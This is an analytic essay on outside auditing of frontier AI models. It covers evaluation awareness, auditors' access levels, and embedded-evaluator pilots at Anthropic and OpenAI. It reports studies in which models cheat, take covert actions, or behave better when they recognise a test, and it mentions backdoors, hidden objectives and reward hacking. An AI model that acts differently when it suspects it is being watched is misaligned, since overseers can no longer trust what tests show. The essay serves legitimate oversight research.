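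*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The models had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model's guess about what the auditor wants may therefore matter more than whether it suspects an audit.

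An early result for Claude Fable 5.2 looks different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one added line reduced the model's rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work covers a single task, and its author calls it very tentative. The line also hinted at the benchmark's purpose by stating that it measured "agent behaviour", so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

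The possible size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of an auditor's test conversations and misbehaves at a rate $r_1$ in those and $r_0$ in the rest. The auditor observes

$$r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0.$$

If conversations with real users are like the unrecognised tests, the rate that matters is $r_0$, the misbehaviour rate in those tests. Suppose an auditor sees misbehaviour in 2% of test conversations, and the model recognises 80% of the conversations as tests. If recognition makes no difference, $r_0$ is also 2%. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, $r_0$ is $0.02/0.20$, or 10%. Hsu and Arnesen's models misbehaved more when they recognised a test, so $r_0$ could also be below 2%. Running more test conversations would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of possible values for $r_0$.

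Researchers with white-box access can estimate the difference by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test and repeating the audit. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. But suspecting a test may also help a model recognise misuse, so suppressing that suspicion could make the model look worse than it is with real users.

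Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Text-only auditors can reduce this problem by making their tests more like real use, and they can measure how recognisable the tests are with a method such as EvalDetectBench. To find out how much recognising the tests changed the results, they would need the company's records of how the model behaves with real users, which Hsu and Arnesen had.

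## What access do outside auditors get, and what do they say they need?

An auditor with full white-box access could still lack a company's records of real conversations, because they are in neither the model's replies nor its weights. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box". It covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, and the results of the company's own tests. Their case against black-box audits concerns both the model's internals and this outside material, and a company could grant access to one without the other.

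### Why replies may not be enough

The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals is that they can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. They have to guess which ones matter, and will tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't cover. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad reply, instead of trying changes one after another. If that search finds little, the auditor has better reason to trust the model. Fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that earlier training hid but did not remove.

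Auditors who see only text also find it hard to study the parts of a system separately. Many chatbots consist of a model and filters that check its inputs and outputs. If such a chatbot refuses to discuss its own weaknesses, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its reply.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can change the model's replies to it without fixing the underlying fault. Calibration would be easy to fake this way. A company could train a model to state lower confidence on questions in the style of a well-known exam, and the model would look well calibrated on those questions while remaining overconfident on others.

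Training data can help auditors trace a fault to its source and choose which tests to run. For some self-reports, the data may be more useful than the weights. If a model denies feeling distress, the training examples would show whether the developer had taught it that reply. If a calibration test's questions appear in the training data, the result is a poor guide to how the model handles new questions. A model card, the summary that companies publish with a model, is much less informative than full records of training and testing.

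Most of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite is about attacks and hidden faults rather than self-knowledge, and all of it predates AuditBench. Later work partly supports them. The teams that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' study had access to the model's weights and training data, and Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapters require both.

### Three levels and the EU's "appropriate" access

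The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies covered by the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access to the model and information about it, and an appropriate amount of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, access can be appropriate by any of three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't define what these mean in practice. They propose three access levels, one for each standard.

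| Level | Access to the model and information about it | Standard in the Code | Releases it might suit | Measurements of self-knowledge it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | "Best practice" | Minor updates, or new models with low risk | Stated confidence, sampling agreement, forecasts of success, self-reports compared with behaviour, hint tests |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability | Token confidence, P(True), cheap detection of silent changes, fine-tuning a model to predict itself |
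| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result | Concept injection, suppression of evaluation awareness, introspection adapters |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the last column applies them to self-knowledge. Probes could belong to AL2 or AL3, depending on whether the company supplies the right activations at AL2.

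The match between levels and standards is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change. At the lower end, companies could meet best practice by giving only black-box access and minimal information. Appendix 3.4 of the Code suggests a higher standard. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that the appendix describes "adequate access" for a company's own evaluators, which includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. If outsiders were entitled to the same access, they would often need something close to AL3.

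A separate standard, AEF-1, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Under that rule, an auditor who measures stated confidence might need only text, while one who tests reports of internal states would need to change the model's activations.

Time can be as limiting as access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators got between zero and more than 20 business days before a release. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time for a calibration test with a few hundred questions, but not for many tests of long tasks. If an auditor wanted to compare forecasts with results on 500 four-hour tasks and could run ten at a time, the runs alone would take 200 hours, or more than eight days.

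### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for deception, bases its case on evaluation awareness. Its main evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages where o3 considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that o3's thoughts about testing affected its behaviour.

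Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found it in 6.5%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases the tools found, although the tools make mistakes too.

Apollo Research concludes from this that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That assumption is a sensible precaution, but it goes further than the evidence. Hsu and Arnesen, for example, found that telling models they were being tested made no significant difference.

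Apollo Research asks companies and governments to ensure that outside evaluators get at least the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, all relevant tools, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a company has an internal way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use an equivalent. It also wants them to have access equivalent to that of the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

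Some of what auditors say they need is text that companies withhold. Charnock and colleagues classify raw reasoning and models without refusals as black-box access, so a company could provide both without revealing any activations. Even the o3 experiment changed only written reasoning, though ordinary customers can't edit that. These would be the easiest requests to grant, and granting them would improve hint tests considerably, because models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer.

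The case for access to activations is less settled. Apollo Research argues, plausibly, that training can suppress activations less easily than words. Internal access is also the only way for an auditor to switch off a model's signs of recognising a test and repeat the audit. But activations can be hard to interpret, as the mixed results of AuditBench's activation tools suggest. Apollo Research also has a stake in the outcome because it conducts such evaluations itself.

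### What a company risks

A company that hands over a model's weights can't take them back. Apollo Research, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper with Casper, accepts that companies have serious reasons to fear theft. A thief could use the weights maliciously, or publish them and reduce their commercial value.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

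The risk grows with the number of copies. If ten evaluators each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing a model's weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

Companies can also lose secrets other than the weights. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Leaked information about safety filters and how to get round them would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

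Giving auditors access also takes staff time. Few people at a company may know how to set it up securely, and they may already be busy. An engineer who spends a month building an interface for one auditor can't use that month to fix faults that other auditors have found.

A company could also doubt that white-box tools are good enough to justify giving outsiders white-box access, since the tools had mixed results in AuditBench and failed in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. But outside researchers can't improve the tools for frontier models without being able to use them on those models.

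A more basic objection is that users only see the text. If a model gives 95% confidence in its answers and is right 70% of the time, its stated confidence will mislead users whatever its activations contain, and an auditor can measure the error from text. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated, but it is largely right for stated confidence.

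The objection is weaker for rare behaviour, because users together see far more text than any auditor. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million conversations. An auditor who runs 3,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of seeing it. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily.

### Access without copying

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on a model but can't copy its parameters. For example, an auditor could train a probe by sending marked questions to the company's server through a research API. The server would run the model, record its activations, train the probe and return a score for each new answer.

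Limiting how much data leaves the server protects the weights well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so copying it at ten megabytes a day would take 274 years. The same limit does little to protect small secrets, such as the model's hidden dimension. The number of weights in the probe could reveal that dimension if the server returned the probe itself, so the company might agree to return only the scores.

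Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to protect the integrity of their private test sets. A company that saw the questions in a calibration test could train its next model on them. Bucknall et al. therefore argue that secure access should provide "mutual privacy". Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly look for safeguards that protect both evaluators and the company's model data during remote tests.

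Confidential computing could provide some of this. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The company would supply the weights, the auditor would supply the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that it had run the agreed computation. Otherwise the auditor has to trust that the server ran the right model.

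These methods are not yet ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say the methods probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time. Apollo Research considers white-box access compatible with security but leaves the technical details of the necessary infrastructure for researchers to work out.

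For protecting documents, Charnock and colleagues list confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries use. A named contact person and standard terms would save staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of expanded access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. But companies have mostly volunteered for black-box tests, which is little evidence of whether they would find deeper access worthwhile.

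A research API works best when an auditor knows in advance which computation to run. An auditor following an unexpected lead may need a different tool or document each day, and one way to provide these is to bring the auditor into the company.

### From release tests to embedded evaluators

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4. For GPT-5, it coordinated outside tests of long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other things. Anthropic gave US and UK government testers access to its systems at various stages of development. Outside evaluators in general had less access. In a January 2026 review, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators often had black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, and days rather than weeks to use it.

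The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. It considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability.

Access had already begun to widen in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

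By September, Apollo Research was arguing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. It gave three reasons: a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and the model may recognise a test. It added that testing the final version could not have caught the recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

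That month, the leaders of several frontier companies called for controls on the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research welcomed this but warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims.

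Claims about a model's self-knowledge could be made specific enough to test. For example, an evaluator can test the claim that "this model's stated confidence is within five points of its accuracy on these tasks", but not the claim that "this model is honest about itself".

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic, the first of the two companies to announce an arrangement, said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could examine that information and share their conclusions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work as evaluators for the company.

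EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. That access could well include log-probabilities and activations, but the article doesn't confirm this or specify whether the team can use the weights directly. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

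Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners. METR's evaluators also work on site, but they are there by agreement, whereas bank examiners have legal powers over the banks they inspect. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement. It covered AI's effect on the company's research rather than any model's self-knowledge, but it is an early test of how redaction works. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, which sounds broader than the predefined categories in the EconoTimes article. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

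METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them, to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore know what METR concluded and how much evidence they are missing, but can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

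Redactions have mattered less in other cases. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025 and judged the redactions justified on balance. The subject could explain the difference, since competitors would want evidence about how a company speeds up its research. Evidence about whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy would probably be less sensitive.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

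On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and access differ considerably.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control, whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. The last question is close to the problem of hidden reasons, because it is about how far a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

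*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the access terms for the other assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results). It can sample replies from different stages of the run and read monitoring records. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

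Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read raw chains of thought, past transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company granted or refused.

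The table compares the published terms of all five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access to log-probabilities, activations or weights | Publication | Redaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not specified, but similar to the company's risk teams | By METR, with no veto | Predefined categories, as judged by Anthropic | EconoTimes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not specified; selected models and training checkpoints | Two reports by Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
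| METR at OpenAI | Not specified; can sample from checkpoints | By METR, under OpenAI's general terms | Confidential information | Mowshowitz; OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None mentioned; raw chains of thought | By Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, which implies activations | Some findings, by Goodfire | Confidential information, under OpenAI's general terms | Mowshowitz; OpenAI |

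Only Goodfire's agreement clearly provides access to activations, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, Transluce appears to have black-box access to the models but substantial information about them. None of their three levels fits this combination, because each higher level combines deeper access with more information.

Such an arrangement could still be very useful for studying self-knowledge. With raw reasoning and old transcripts, an auditor could check whether a model's explanations leave out reasons that appear in its reasoning, but not whether the explanations or the reasoning describe the underlying computation.

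The agreements also restrict what assessors can repeat from conversations. Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

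Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Transluce's announcement supports the criticism, since it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. However, these are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

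### Access and evidence

An evaluator with full access may still not know what to conclude. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

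The objection applies less to calibration than to reports of internal states. Calibration has standard measures, and other people can repeat the tests. Researchers still disagree about what would count as a successful report of internal states, so if someone examined a model's activations privately, readers would have to rely on the examiner's judgment.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators need suitable expertise, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. She also said that the software around a model can matter so much that a weaker model outperforms a stronger one. An agent's forecast of success with one set of tools may therefore be wrong with another, even if the weights are identical.

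### Who still has only text

These arrangements don't change what ordinary customers can see. Academics, journalists, small audit firms and regulators without a special agreement usually have to test commercial models through public APIs. Many of those APIs return no log-probabilities and at most a summary of the model's reasoning. These auditors can still do valuable work, as Barkan and colleagues did from a single laptop, but they can't run white-box checks on the strongest commercial models.

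Some companies offer outsiders other kinds of access. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on how people use AI. In a pilot, it let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data through a tool that protects users' privacy. Researchers could use this kind of access to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, without seeing its weights or activations.

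Outside auditors can instead run experiments on internals with an open-weight model. A university group could repeat Lindsey's concept injections on its own computers with Qwen or Llama, without risking any company's secrets. The results would apply to the model tested, but could not show whether the latest Claude or GPT model reports its internal states any better.
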